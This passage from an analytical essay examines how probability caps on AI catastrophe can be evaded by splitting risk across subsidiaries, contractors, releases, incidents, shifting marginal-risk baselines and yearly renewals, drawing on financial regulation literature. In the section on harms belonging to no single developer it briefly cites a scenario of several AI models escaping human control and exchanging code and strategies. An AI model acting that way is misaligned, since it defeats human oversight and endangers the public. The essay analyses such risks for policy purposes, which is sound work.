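| Unlimited | An infinite amount, for at least one risk |
| Infinite | An infinite amount, for every risk |

VaR belongs to the last class. Wang shows that, within two broad families of risk measures, only the coherent ones are free of regulatory arbitrage. CVaR is coherent, so splitting a risk cannot lower the total charge based on it.

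The proof in Righi and Moresco (2020), *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, shows how a firm can reduce the sum of its units' VaRs without limit. At α = 1%, the firm divides the future into 101 equally likely states and sets up 101 units, one for each state. Each unit loses $1 billion in its own state and gains $10 million in each of the other 100. In every state, one unit's loss cancels the others' gains, so the bets don't affect the firm as a whole. But each unit loses money with a probability of just under 1%, so its VaR is a gain of $10 million. Together the bets take $1.01 billion off the sum of the VaRs, and this reduction grows in proportion to the size of the bets. A 102nd unit carries the firm's real business. *Intragroup transfers, intragroup diversification and their risk assessment* (2015) finds a similar loophole for groups that measure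 risk with VaR and transfer assets among their members. It also finds that convex measures, which include all the coherent ones, close the loophole.

The side bets are impossible with physical harm, because no unit can cause a negative number of deaths to offset another's. Splitting can therefore reduce the measured total to zero but no lower. This offers a regulator little reassurance, because every unit passes when the measured total is zero.

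### Consolidated accounts

The obvious remedy is for the regulator to treat the group as one company, adding up the subsidiaries' losses in each scenario before computing VaR. Transfers between subsidiaries then cancel, because what one pays another receives, and the holding company's figure in the example returns to $400 million however many subsidiaries it creates.

Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, examines how well splitting works for European insurers. Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurance, requires each insurer to hold enough capital to limit its chance of ruin within a year to 0.5%, which is a VaR limit at α = 0.5%. Weber proves that a corporate network can lower its total requirement to the capital it would need in its best possible year, once its members' tail probabilities add up to at least 100%. This takes 200 companies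 at 0.5% each. The result also holds for measures that use more of the distribution than VaR but still leave out the most extreme α of outcomes.

Solvency II essentially requires consolidated accounts for groups, and Weber agrees that these accounts prevent this kind of saving wherever they apply. But he doubts that they would always apply, because a firm could build a network that doesn't legally count as a group, with some of its companies outside the European Economic Area and beyond the reach of the area's supervisors. VaR gives the firm a reason to do this because consolidating may raise its capital requirement, which can't happen under a coherent measure.

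The companies may not even need a common owner. Embrechts and colleagues model a market in which independent firms can pay each other to take over losses, and each firm minimises its own VaR plus what it pays. Each firm's share must be between zero and the whole loss. If the chance of any loss is no greater than the sum of the firms' tolerances, the same split is a market equilibrium, and the price of shifting a loss is zero because no firm will pay to get rid of a loss that doesn't count towards its own VaR. Firms care about more than capital, so they also study firms that minimise their expected loss plus the cost of capital. The same split is still an equilibrium under slightly stricter conditions.

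Weber thinks some of the problem would remain even if every country enforced consolidation. Each subsidiary has limited liability, so its owners can lose no more than they put in. A group can move assets out of a subsidiary before trouble arrives, let it default, and leave its creditors or policyholders with the loss. A consolidated balance sheet doesn't reflect that option. He therefore argues that consolidation should come with joint liability, so that the whole group is responsible for each member's debts.

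All of this is theory. Weber's transfers are contracts on the network's own balance sheet, and he leaves to later research how a firm could write them on traded securities, or at least on quantities its managers can't easily manipulate. There is better evidence that companies rearrange themselves around rules that apply to only some of their parts, though without using Galichon's slices. *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm* studies US holding companies that own both banks, which face strict capital rules, and lightly regulated affiliates. After the bank rules tightened in 2015, the holding companies moved equity from the affiliates into the banks. Those banks built up 5 to 8 percentage points more excess capital than comparable banks without a holding company, but the groups' total equity, assets and lending did not change. A supervisor who looked only at the banks would have seen a large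 improvement.

### What an AI developer can and cannot divide

Galichon's contracts work because a financial loss falls on whoever has agreed to pay it. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, no contract can move the deaths from one subsidiary to another, though it can move the legal liability for them. A regulator should therefore attribute each catastrophe to the company whose activity caused it, because attributing it to the company that is liable would reopen the loophole.

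The random draw doesn't carry over well from finance to AI either. Suppose a developer plans one training run with a 4.9% chance of catastrophe and draws lots to decide which of five subsidiaries will carry it out. Each subsidiary has just under a 1% chance of catastrophe before the draw, but afterward one has 4.9% and the others have none. In finance, the parent can wait to draw until the loss has occurred, long after the regulator has set the capital. An AI developer has to draw before the training run starts, because a subsidiary must carry it out, so an assessor who measures the risk once the work is assigned will find the 4.9%.

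Activities are easier to divide. If the developer's 4.9% risk comes from five independent projects at 1% each, the developer can put each project in its own subsidiary, and all five will meet a 1% cap that the developer as a whole would fail. A developer could divide the risk of customer misuse in much the same way, by offering one model through five companies that each serve a fifth of the users. Each company would then account for about a fifth of the chance that some user causes a catastrophe. This would not divide a risk that arises in training, before the model has customers.

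A developer can also split its risk by using contractors. A developer with a 1.5% risk could hand part of its deployment, along with 0.7 percentage points of the risk, to an outside company, and both would then be under 1%. The direct equivalent of consolidated accounts is to assess a developer together with its subsidiaries and anyone working on its behalf. How well that works depends on whether the law counts affiliates and contractors as part of the developer, and Weber's doubts about networks that don't legally count as groups also apply here.

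Joint liability is a weaker remedy for AI than for insurance. It keeps an insurance group from abandoning a subsidiary's debts, and it works because the rest of the group has the money to pay them. After a large enough AI catastrophe, no company could pay for the harm, and the people who died could not be compensated. The threat of joint liability might still make a parent company more careful beforehand, as long as the group could pay for the potential damage.

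### Splitting that nobody planned

Independent rivals divide the world's risk among themselves without any scheme to hide it. Five unrelated developers, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, have a combined chance of 4.9%, the same as the developer with five subsidiaries. To get the most risk out of five 1% tolerances, a holding company would have to arrange its contracts so that no two subsidiaries ever bore losses in the same year, which would bring the combined chance to exactly 5%. Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2024), in *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures*, describe parties to such arrangements as "essentially gambling against each other". For five units, the contracts add only a tenth of a percentage point to the combined chance under independence. If the first catastrophe ends the race, as in Gan's model, rivals reach the full 5% with no contracts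 at all.

Splitting hides less risk when the losses share causes. Galichon calls losses that rise and fall together the regulator's best case, because dividing them hides nothing from VaR. That description fits AI less well, because the worst possible year may be one in which every developer fails at once.

A new developer may bring new activity, and a per-developer cap gives it its own 1% risk allowance. Splitting an existing developer into five, by contrast, changes how risk is measured but not the world's risk. The cost of building frontier models limits how often new developers enter, much as Galichon's penalty limits the number of subsidiaries. But developers pay that cost for reasons unrelated to the cap, and if the cost falls, more of them can enter and the total risk permitted rises.

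Consolidation can't correct for this, because rival developers share no parent company and so don't form a group that a regulator could assess as a whole or hold jointly liable. Each can report its own risk honestly and stay under 1% without knowing how much risk the others add.

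## Choosing whether the cap covers a release, an incident or a developer

So far the cap has covered one developer for one year. A regulator could just as easily apply the same 1% to each model release, or to each kind of catastrophe that a release might cause. Suppose three developers each release four models in a year, and assessors check every release for five kinds of catastrophe, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid. The union bound gives the most that each version of the rule permits:

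| The 1% cap applies to each | Number of units | Highest total chance permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 | 3% |
| Release | 12 | 12% |
| Kind of catastrophe, at each release | 60 | 60% |

The true total would probably be far below 60%, since few models would come close to the limit on all five counts. But the rule would still allow 60%, and the number of units in the last row depends on how finely someone divides the dangers. A model with a 2% chance of enabling a pandemic fails a 1% cap, but it passes if its developer reports four families of pathogen separately, at 0.5% each.

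Older industries include a unit in their risk limits. The US aviation limit is per flight-hour, and the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Anyone can multiply a per-plant limit by the number of plants to estimate the total risk, but they can't do the same with "a 1% risk of catastrophe" because it has no unit, such as a release or a developer.

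### The individuation objection

Philosophers use the term "individuation" for the problem of deciding what counts as one risk. It comes up in the debate over the *de minimis* principle, which lets a decision-maker ignore any risk that is small enough. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that every version of the principle fails because of this problem.

They start by observing that "small enough" depends on context. A one-in-10,000 risk of death matters little for a group of 100 people but a great deal for a population of billions. The threshold therefore has to vary with the number of people at risk, so whoever defines the group determines whether the risk counts as small enough.

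Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On average ten of them die, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. If these people live in 10,000 towns of 1,000, the chance of a death in any one town is about 0.1%. If each town decides separately that 0.1% is small enough to ignore, together they ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone.

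Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the decision should be made for the whole population, but argue that nobody can do this. A regulator would have to consider the chemical over the long run (they cite a 1986 analysis by Mumpower on this point) and together with every chemical approved later. People therefore can't apply the principle globally, and it gives bad answers when they apply it locally.

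This objection is to ignoring risks, which Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish from accepting them. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects after weighing it against the benefit. A probability cap is supposed to express what society accepts, so the objection doesn't automatically apply. It does apply if a risk that passes the cap is no longer counted. If an assessor finds a 0.9% risk, records a pass, and nobody adds the 0.9% to any total, the regulator is treating it as zero.

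One reply is to change what the threshold measures. The philosopher Martin Smith gives the example of a house that might contain either of two types of asbestos, each with a chance of one in 20,000, but never both. With a threshold of one in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type but not the combined chance of one in 10,000. Smith proposes judging an outcome by how abnormal it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. Finding one type or the other is as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so if the owner may ignore each type separately, the owner may also ignore the possibility of finding either.

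That makes the verdict consistent, but only by making the number of risks irrelevant. A hundred equally abnormal types of asbestos would count the same as one, which doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether many small risks add up to a large one. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object instead that the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal. Extreme levels of radon gas are rarer and deadlier than ordinary ones, so following Smith's rule could mean ignoring the levels most likely to kill people.

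A more practical defence is that the de minimis principle saves effort. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answer two critics, Aven and Seif, who call the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Mumpower pointed out that ignoring tiny risks may lead to the same choices as a full cost-benefit analysis if they cost much more to eliminate than larger ones. But that condition fails in Lundgren and Stefánsson's example of two playground paints that differ only in that one carries a tiny cancer risk. Avoiding the risk is free, yet the principle treats the paints as equal. A cap has the same weakness, since a developer whose risk is already under the cap at 0.9% gains nothing under the rule from a free measure that would lower it to 0.5%.

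For AI, the best approach is probably to choose the widest unit whose risks someone can add up, then set the threshold low enough that the total is tolerable. This looks hopeless for chemicals, because a regulator can't list all the future ones, but a regulator can list the handful of frontier AI developers. It is harder to predict how many models they will release, and nobody can list every incident those models might cause. This favours the developer as the unit over the release or the incident, although it leaves open how the regulator should treat new entrants.

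### What current rules count as one risk

The main rules for frontier AI set thresholds for different things, but none sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of the three leading US developers in July 2026, using the versions in the first three rows below.

| Rule | What the threshold covers | Probability |
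|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Dangerous capabilities of a model, with no threshold for cyberattacks | No figure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | What a model can do, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | For cyberattacks, the expected harm that a model adds | No figure |
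| EU Code of Practice | Each systemic risk that a developer identifies | Optional |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Risks of contributing to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure |

These choices affect verdicts before anyone estimates a probability. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on a model's abilities, while Google DeepMind's depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could reach the first without reaching the second. The same model would trigger no cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy, because the previous version put off deciding on one and version 3.0 dropped the category.

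A threshold works as a cap only if crossing it stops something. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic weakened its pause commitments in version 3.0 of its safety framework, and urges it to reverse the change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

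The EU Code comes closest to requiring a real probability limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), developers that sign the Code commit under Measure 4.1 to clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify. They may express their estimates as a label such as "moderate", a matrix, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. A threshold in the last form would be a VaR limit. But because developers identify the risks themselves, they have some say over how many thresholds there are.

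In California, developers also write much of the standard. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion defines which risks count as catastrophic, but doesn't set how unlikely those risks must be.

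A threshold on a single model has one advantage over a cap on a developer. The developer can't avoid it by moving the model into a subsidiary, because the model can do the same things whoever owns it. But the developer could avoid it by splitting capabilities between models, for example by releasing one that excels at biology and another that excels at hacking. Whether a rule counts affiliates together would matter for the harm thresholds only if somebody added up risks over a whole company. For a law that applies only to large developers, it matters even without that step, because the law must define which companies count towards a developer's size.

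Developers rarely add up risks in this way even within one model. Their frameworks judge risks one at a time, and how to combine them is "often absent or left implicit", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. None of the thresholds in the table limits a sum across developers either. The developers know that the sum matters. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI instead takes other developers into account through marginal risk.

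### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline, such as a world without AI or a world with the models already on the market. There are good reasons to regulate marginal risk. People attempted cyberattacks and bioterrorism long before language models existed, and no developer can reduce those risks to zero. If a model gives attackers nothing that they couldn't already get easily elsewhere, restricting it burdens its users and protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download. It recommends the heaviest scrutiny for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them.

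Marginal risk is also easier to estimate. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) criticize how developers use marginal risk but call the general approach sensible, because comparisons can be informative even when the absolute probabilities are very uncertain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to make the comparison. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate each step for an attacker without a language model, drawing on historical rates, case studies and expert review. They then estimate the same steps for an attacker with the model, and the difference is the model's marginal risk.

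Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They recommend using marginal risk only for existing dangers that AI makes worse. Loss of control over an AI system could not happen before AI existed, so its baseline is zero and its marginal risk equals its total risk.

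### How the baseline drifts

The problem arises when the baseline changes. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies were inconsistent about which baseline they use.

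Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 1% without AI. Developers then release thirty models, each slightly better than the last, and each raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points. A regulator allows any release whose marginal risk is at most 0.5 points.

| Release | Marginal risk, post-AI baseline | Marginal risk, pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
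| 5th | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 6th | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 30th | 0.1 points | 3.0 points |

With the pre-AI baseline, the sixth release fails. With the post-AI baseline all thirty pass, and the chance of a pandemic rises from 1% to 4%. If Rₖ is the total risk after release k, then

R₃₀ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₃₀ − R₂₉) = 30 × 0.1 = 3 points

The intermediate terms cancel, so the increases add up exactly. Unlike the sums for separate developers, this sum does not assume independence, because each term is already a change in the total.

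The drift is faster if the limit is relative. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. For example, if the limit allows each release to add 5% to the current risk, and each release adds the full 5%, the risk after thirty releases is 4.3 times what it was at the start.

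*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this gradual rise in risk to slowly heating a frog in water, and says it is more likely because developers have no shared baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from the same cause. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the right threshold for release. Alaga and Chen want developers to state their baseline and to be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

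A fixed baseline solves only part of this. It works in the table because each model does everything its predecessors did, so the latest model's risk includes theirs. If thirty unrelated models each made a different kind of attack possible, each would add 0.1 points to the risk in a world without AI. All thirty would pass under either baseline, and only a limit on the total would catch the combined increase of about 3 points.

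### Measuring against competitors

Some developers use a rival's model as the baseline. Williams and colleagues found that, of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, at least six refer in it to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework is the most specific. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but only if it can rigorously confirm that this has happened and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

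If every developer followed the last condition, standards would not spiral downwards, because none could go below another. But if one developer ignored it, the others could all sink towards that developer's standards. As Williams and colleagues say, the least responsible developer would set the baseline for everyone. European transport regulation instead requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

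The type of danger determines whether lower safeguards would leave total risk unchanged. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say this would happen only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. The problem is worse for loss of control, because a second model with a 1% chance of escaping could double the risk.

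There is also a mathematical reason for distrust. Suppose all the other developers together have a chance B of causing a catastrophe this year, and one more developer has an independent chance p. Its marginal risk is

[1 − (1 − B)(1 − p)] − B = p(1 − B)

A developer's marginal risk shrinks as its rivals become more dangerous. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* argued that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply considers three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 99.2%, but it would still be 96% without any one of them, so each has a marginal risk of 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total. If each developer's risk is 0.9%, the effect is negligible, because marginal risk only falls to 0.88 points. The effect matters when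 the total is already high, which is when a regulator most needs the rule to work. Koessler and colleagues noted that this gives developers an incentive to behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

When models are interchangeable, the marginal risk of each can be zero. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model is critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two developers each release a model good enough for the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could happen with the other one, even though there would be no attack if neither had been released. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

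### Incidents that stay below the line

A rule that applies to each incident separately can instead miss damage that adds up over a year. SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, so two cyberattacks that cost $600 million each fall below its $1 billion threshold, even though the year's damage totals $1.2 billion. The law also sets separate thresholds for people and property, so an incident that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property falls below both.

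Suppose each of those two attacks has a 10% chance of happening in a given year. The chance that any one incident crosses the line is zero. The chance that the year's damage crosses it is 1% if the attacks are independent, and 10% if a single flaw in a model makes both possible. When no incident is large enough to cross the line alone, shared causes therefore make a bad year more likely, which is the reverse of their effect on full-size catastrophes.

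Cybercrime already causes most of its damage this way. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures of $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024 from 859,532 complaints, or about $19,000 per complaint. If AI increased those losses by a tenth, it would add $1.66 billion of damage without any single crime coming near the line. Their estimate of worldwide damage, which includes spending on defence, is about $500 billion a year, so a 0.2% rise would be $1 billion.

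"Incident" is also open to interpretation. If an attacker uses one vulnerability to shut down forty hospitals over a week, a regulator might count one incident while the developer counts forty. A rule can reduce such disputes by treating all harm from the same flaw, or from the same attacker within a fixed period, as one incident.

The alternative is to count the whole year's harm. Anterola and colleagues do this for misuse by multiplying the expected number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average harm of a success. They add up the results for each type of attack and subtract the same sum without AI. Expected harms add exactly, so splitting a $1.2 billion loss into two incidents doesn't change the result.

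This approach has drawbacks. Losses from ordinary cybercrime exceed $1 billion every year, so an annual threshold is useful only if the regulator subtracts a baseline, which brings back the problem of drift. An average also can't distinguish a certain loss of 1,000 lives from a 0.1% chance of losing a million. Finally, someone has to supply the numbers, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for cyberattacks as illustrative and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a figure.

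### Harms that belong to no single developer

A 1% cap on each of n developers limits the chance of a catastrophe to n% only if every possible catastrophe appears in at least one developer's estimate, and some may appear in none. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warned that the models in a family could each stay below the threshold for catastrophic risk but together exceed it.

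Kasirzadeh gives two ways this could happen. An attacker might combine models that are each safe alone, for instance by giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one without safeguards. Or automation might spread through many parts of the economy until the cumulative effect is catastrophic, even though no single system is dangerous. Williams and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which several models escape human control and exchange code and strategies.

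If q is the chance of a catastrophe that arises only from such interactions, the union bound becomes

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + q

If three developers are each at 0.9% and q is 2%, the total chance can reach 4.7%, well over the 3% maximum that the caps seem to guarantee.

Whether an estimate includes these harms depends on how the rule describes causation. The first version of Anthropic's policy, the 2023 one Kasirzadeh was writing about, covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. That wording leaves out most interactions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover risks of contributing materially to the harm, so a single catastrophe could count against several developers.

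If every contributor includes the shared 2% in its own estimate, the ceiling of n% holds again. But then each exceeds the 1% cap because of a risk it may be unable to reduce alone. The regulator could instead set a total limit and reserve part of it for such risks, which it can't do with separate caps.

Shared components make it even less clear who is responsible for a risk. Tse and colleagues note that when many products are built on a few open base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them, and a fix from the original developer works only if the other developers choose to install it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no standard way to list such dependencies or to decide who is responsible where two systems meet. Raman and colleagues include cascading and simultaneous failures in their definition of intolerable risk, but the definition doesn't assign responsibility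 for them to anyone.

It is also unclear who could measure q. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but doubts how well the results would carry over to the real world. Developers have occasionally evaluated each other's models, but testing combinations is a much larger job. The twelve releases in the opening example form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and a thirteenth release would add twelve more pairs.

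## Checking caps that renew every year

A 1% cap permits more risk the longer it stays in force. How much more depends on each year's hazard, meaning the chance of a catastrophe in that year given that none has happened before. If the hazards in years 1 to T are h₁, …, h_T, the world gets through year 1 with probability 1 − h₁, then through year 2 with probability 1 − h₂, and so on. The chance of a catastrophe within T years is therefore

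1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

This looks like the formula for independent developers, but it doesn't assume independence, because each hazard is already conditional on having survived until then.

A constant yearly hazard h reaches the total limit τ after T years when (1 − h)^T = 1 − τ, so h = 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/T). This is close to τ/T when τ is small.

| Years | Total at 1% a year | Yearly hazard that keeps the total at 1% |
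|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | 26.0% | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 100 | 63.4% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Three independent developers who each stay at the cap for ten years run the same total as one developer over thirty years, 26%.

Caps can also renew more often than once a year, as in the AI Futures Project's example of 1% per company per month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds up monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard H and converts it to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). For one company, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. For three companies at the cap, H is 0.36 and the chance is 30%.

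These totals are the most a cap permits, and the actual risk can be much lower. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling on the combined hazard from all companies is 0.0492 a month. Thirty months at that ceiling would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. Under one policy he studies, developers spend the first year only on safety research, then resume building stronger models. The hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end, and the total chance of catastrophe is 8%.

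A cap also has to specify that it limits the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. At a constant 1% hazard, the chance, as estimated today, that catastrophe will come in year 100 is only 0.37%, because it would probably have happened earlier. A cap that instead allowed a 1% chance, as estimated today, for each calendar year would let the hazard rise to 2% by year 51 and 100% by year 100.

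A clean record is weak evidence that developers are obeying the cap. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the annual hazard is 0.1%, 90% if it is 1%, and 60% if it is 5%.

### Converting a lifetime limit into a yearly one

Bridge engineers start from the total. The US design specifications for bridges, known as AASHTO LRFD, aim for a reliability index of 3.5 over a bridge's life. This means that the average margin between the bridge's strength and its load is 3.5 standard deviations. On a bell curve, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is then 0.0233%, or about 1 in 4,300. For a typical service life of 75 years, the yearly equivalent is

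1 − (1 − 0.000233)^(1/75) ≈ 0.0000031

or about 1 in 320,000. A 1% yearly cap permits a total of 53% over the same 75 years, more than 2,000 times the bridge target.

The conversion spreads the risk evenly over time, but real hazards are seldom even. A bridge weakens with age, so its hazard may be lower than average when it is new and higher when it is old. The hazard in Gan's scenario is far more uneven. At full speed, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three of 18 months. If a total limit were divided into equal monthly caps, the caps would go mostly unused for a year and then stop development near the end, even if the total risk was acceptable.

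Control engineers, who design the software that steers vehicles and machines, have studied whether to limit risk at each moment or over a whole journey. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) points out that a system can meet its risk limit at every step and still have a high risk over the journey. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) use the union bound to calculate the limit for each step. If the total risk over N steps can be at most τ, each step can have a risk of at most τ/N.

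They object that the union bound becomes very conservative on long missions because it ignores how failures at different steps are related. If a drone strays into forbidden airspace for ten steps in a row, for example, the union bound counts all ten. This matters little for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If the risk is exactly 0.01% in each of 100 years, the total risk is 0.995%, so dividing a 1% limit by 100 makes the yearly cap only slightly stricter than necessary.

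### Passing a yearly cap by slowing down

A developer can spread a risk over several years, much as a firm can spread one over several subsidiaries. Whether this changes the total depends on where the risk comes from. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *step hazard* and *state hazard*. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and depends on how far capability advances. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and grows with every month it stays there.

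Suppose a planned advance carries a step hazard of 3%, and the models already in use carry a state hazard of 0.2% a year. If the developer makes the whole advance in one year, the hazard is 3.2%, which fails a 1% cap. If it spreads the advance evenly over four years, the hazard is 0.75% + 0.2% = 0.95% a year, which passes each year. But this compounds to 3.7% over the four years, more than the 3.2% from the one-year plan, because the developer has added three years of state hazard without removing any step hazard.

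Slowing down lowers the total only if something useful happens in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of every later hazard. A year's pause at the start therefore cuts the rest of the cumulative hazard by almost two thirds, and the wait adds little hazard because the early models are not very dangerous. If research in the four-year example cut each year's hazard to 70% of the previous year's, the total would be 2.4%, and slowing down would be worthwhile.

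Gan fitted the 8.3% to the AI Futures Project's own judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Without an estimate, a regulator can't tell whether a slowdown reduces risk or only postpones it.

### Caps that fall over time

As with an endless series of independent developers, the permitted total under a constant yearly cap approaches 100%. It stays below 100% only if the yearly caps have a finite sum. Let H be the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … over all years. By the union bound, the chance of a catastrophe is at most H. Because 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the chance of surviving every year is at most e^(−H), which is zero if H is infinite. If H is finite and no single year is certain to bring catastrophe, the chance of surviving every year is above zero.

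A schedule that halves the cap each year meets the condition. If the caps are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, they add up to 1%, and the total chance of catastrophe is at most 0.997%, however long the schedule runs. But the caps soon become too small for anyone to verify, falling to about 1 in 100,000 in year ten and 1 in 105 million in year 20.

A slower decline can also keep the total risk limited. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He imagines a risk of 1% in the first century that falls by a tenth each century after that, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. These figures add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90.46%. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average.

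A cap can also fall every year without having a finite sum. If it is 1% in year 1, half of that in year 2, a third in year 3 and so on, the sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain if every year's hazard is at the cap. Yet the cumulative risk is only 5.1% after a century and takes more than 10²⁹ years to reach 50%. Conversely, the forum post *What is existential security* notes that a constant annual risk can be tolerable if it is tiny, because 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. A regulator therefore needs to know the sum over the period it cares about, and whether the cap has a finite sum matters only if that period has no end.

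Ord gives two reasons to hope that the real hazard can fall along with the cap. Better institutions and a better understanding of the risks would protect many later centuries at once, and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that as people grow richer, they value additional consumption less and survival more, so they give up more consumption for safety. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard rises at first and then falls fast enough for its sum over time to be finite.

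They also argue against permanent freezes. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology and is never zero. Stopping progress permanently keeps the hazard constant, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Moving faster towards a safer level lowers the total risk, because the world spends less time in danger. That conclusion depends on later technology being safer and on every relevant technology speeding up together. It also fails when each new step creates the risk, because speeding up then leaves the total unchanged or can raise it.

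### The reset problem

A regulator could replace yearly caps with a rule that all future risk total at most 1%. This is no stricter than a yearly 1% cap if each year's planners apply the rule afresh. In year 1, the planners take a 1% risk and plan to take none afterwards, which complies. If the world survives, the planners in year 2 count only the risk still ahead, so they can make the same plan. If this continues for ten years, every plan complies, but the total risk is 9.6%, the same as under the yearly cap.

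Even if planners sincerely adopt the halving schedule, which starts at 0.5%, they run a 0.5% risk every year if they restart it annually. The total risk is then 4.9% over ten years and 39% over a century.

If planners foresee the resets and expect their successors to take a 1% risk every year, the future total exceeds 1% even if the planners take no risk themselves. They can't comply with the rule unless they can bind their successors.

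The remedy is to carry the remaining allowance forward. If the total limit is B and the first year's hazard is h, then B = h + (1 − h)b, where b is the total risk allowed after year 1 to a world that survives it. Solving for b gives

b = (B − h) / (1 − h)

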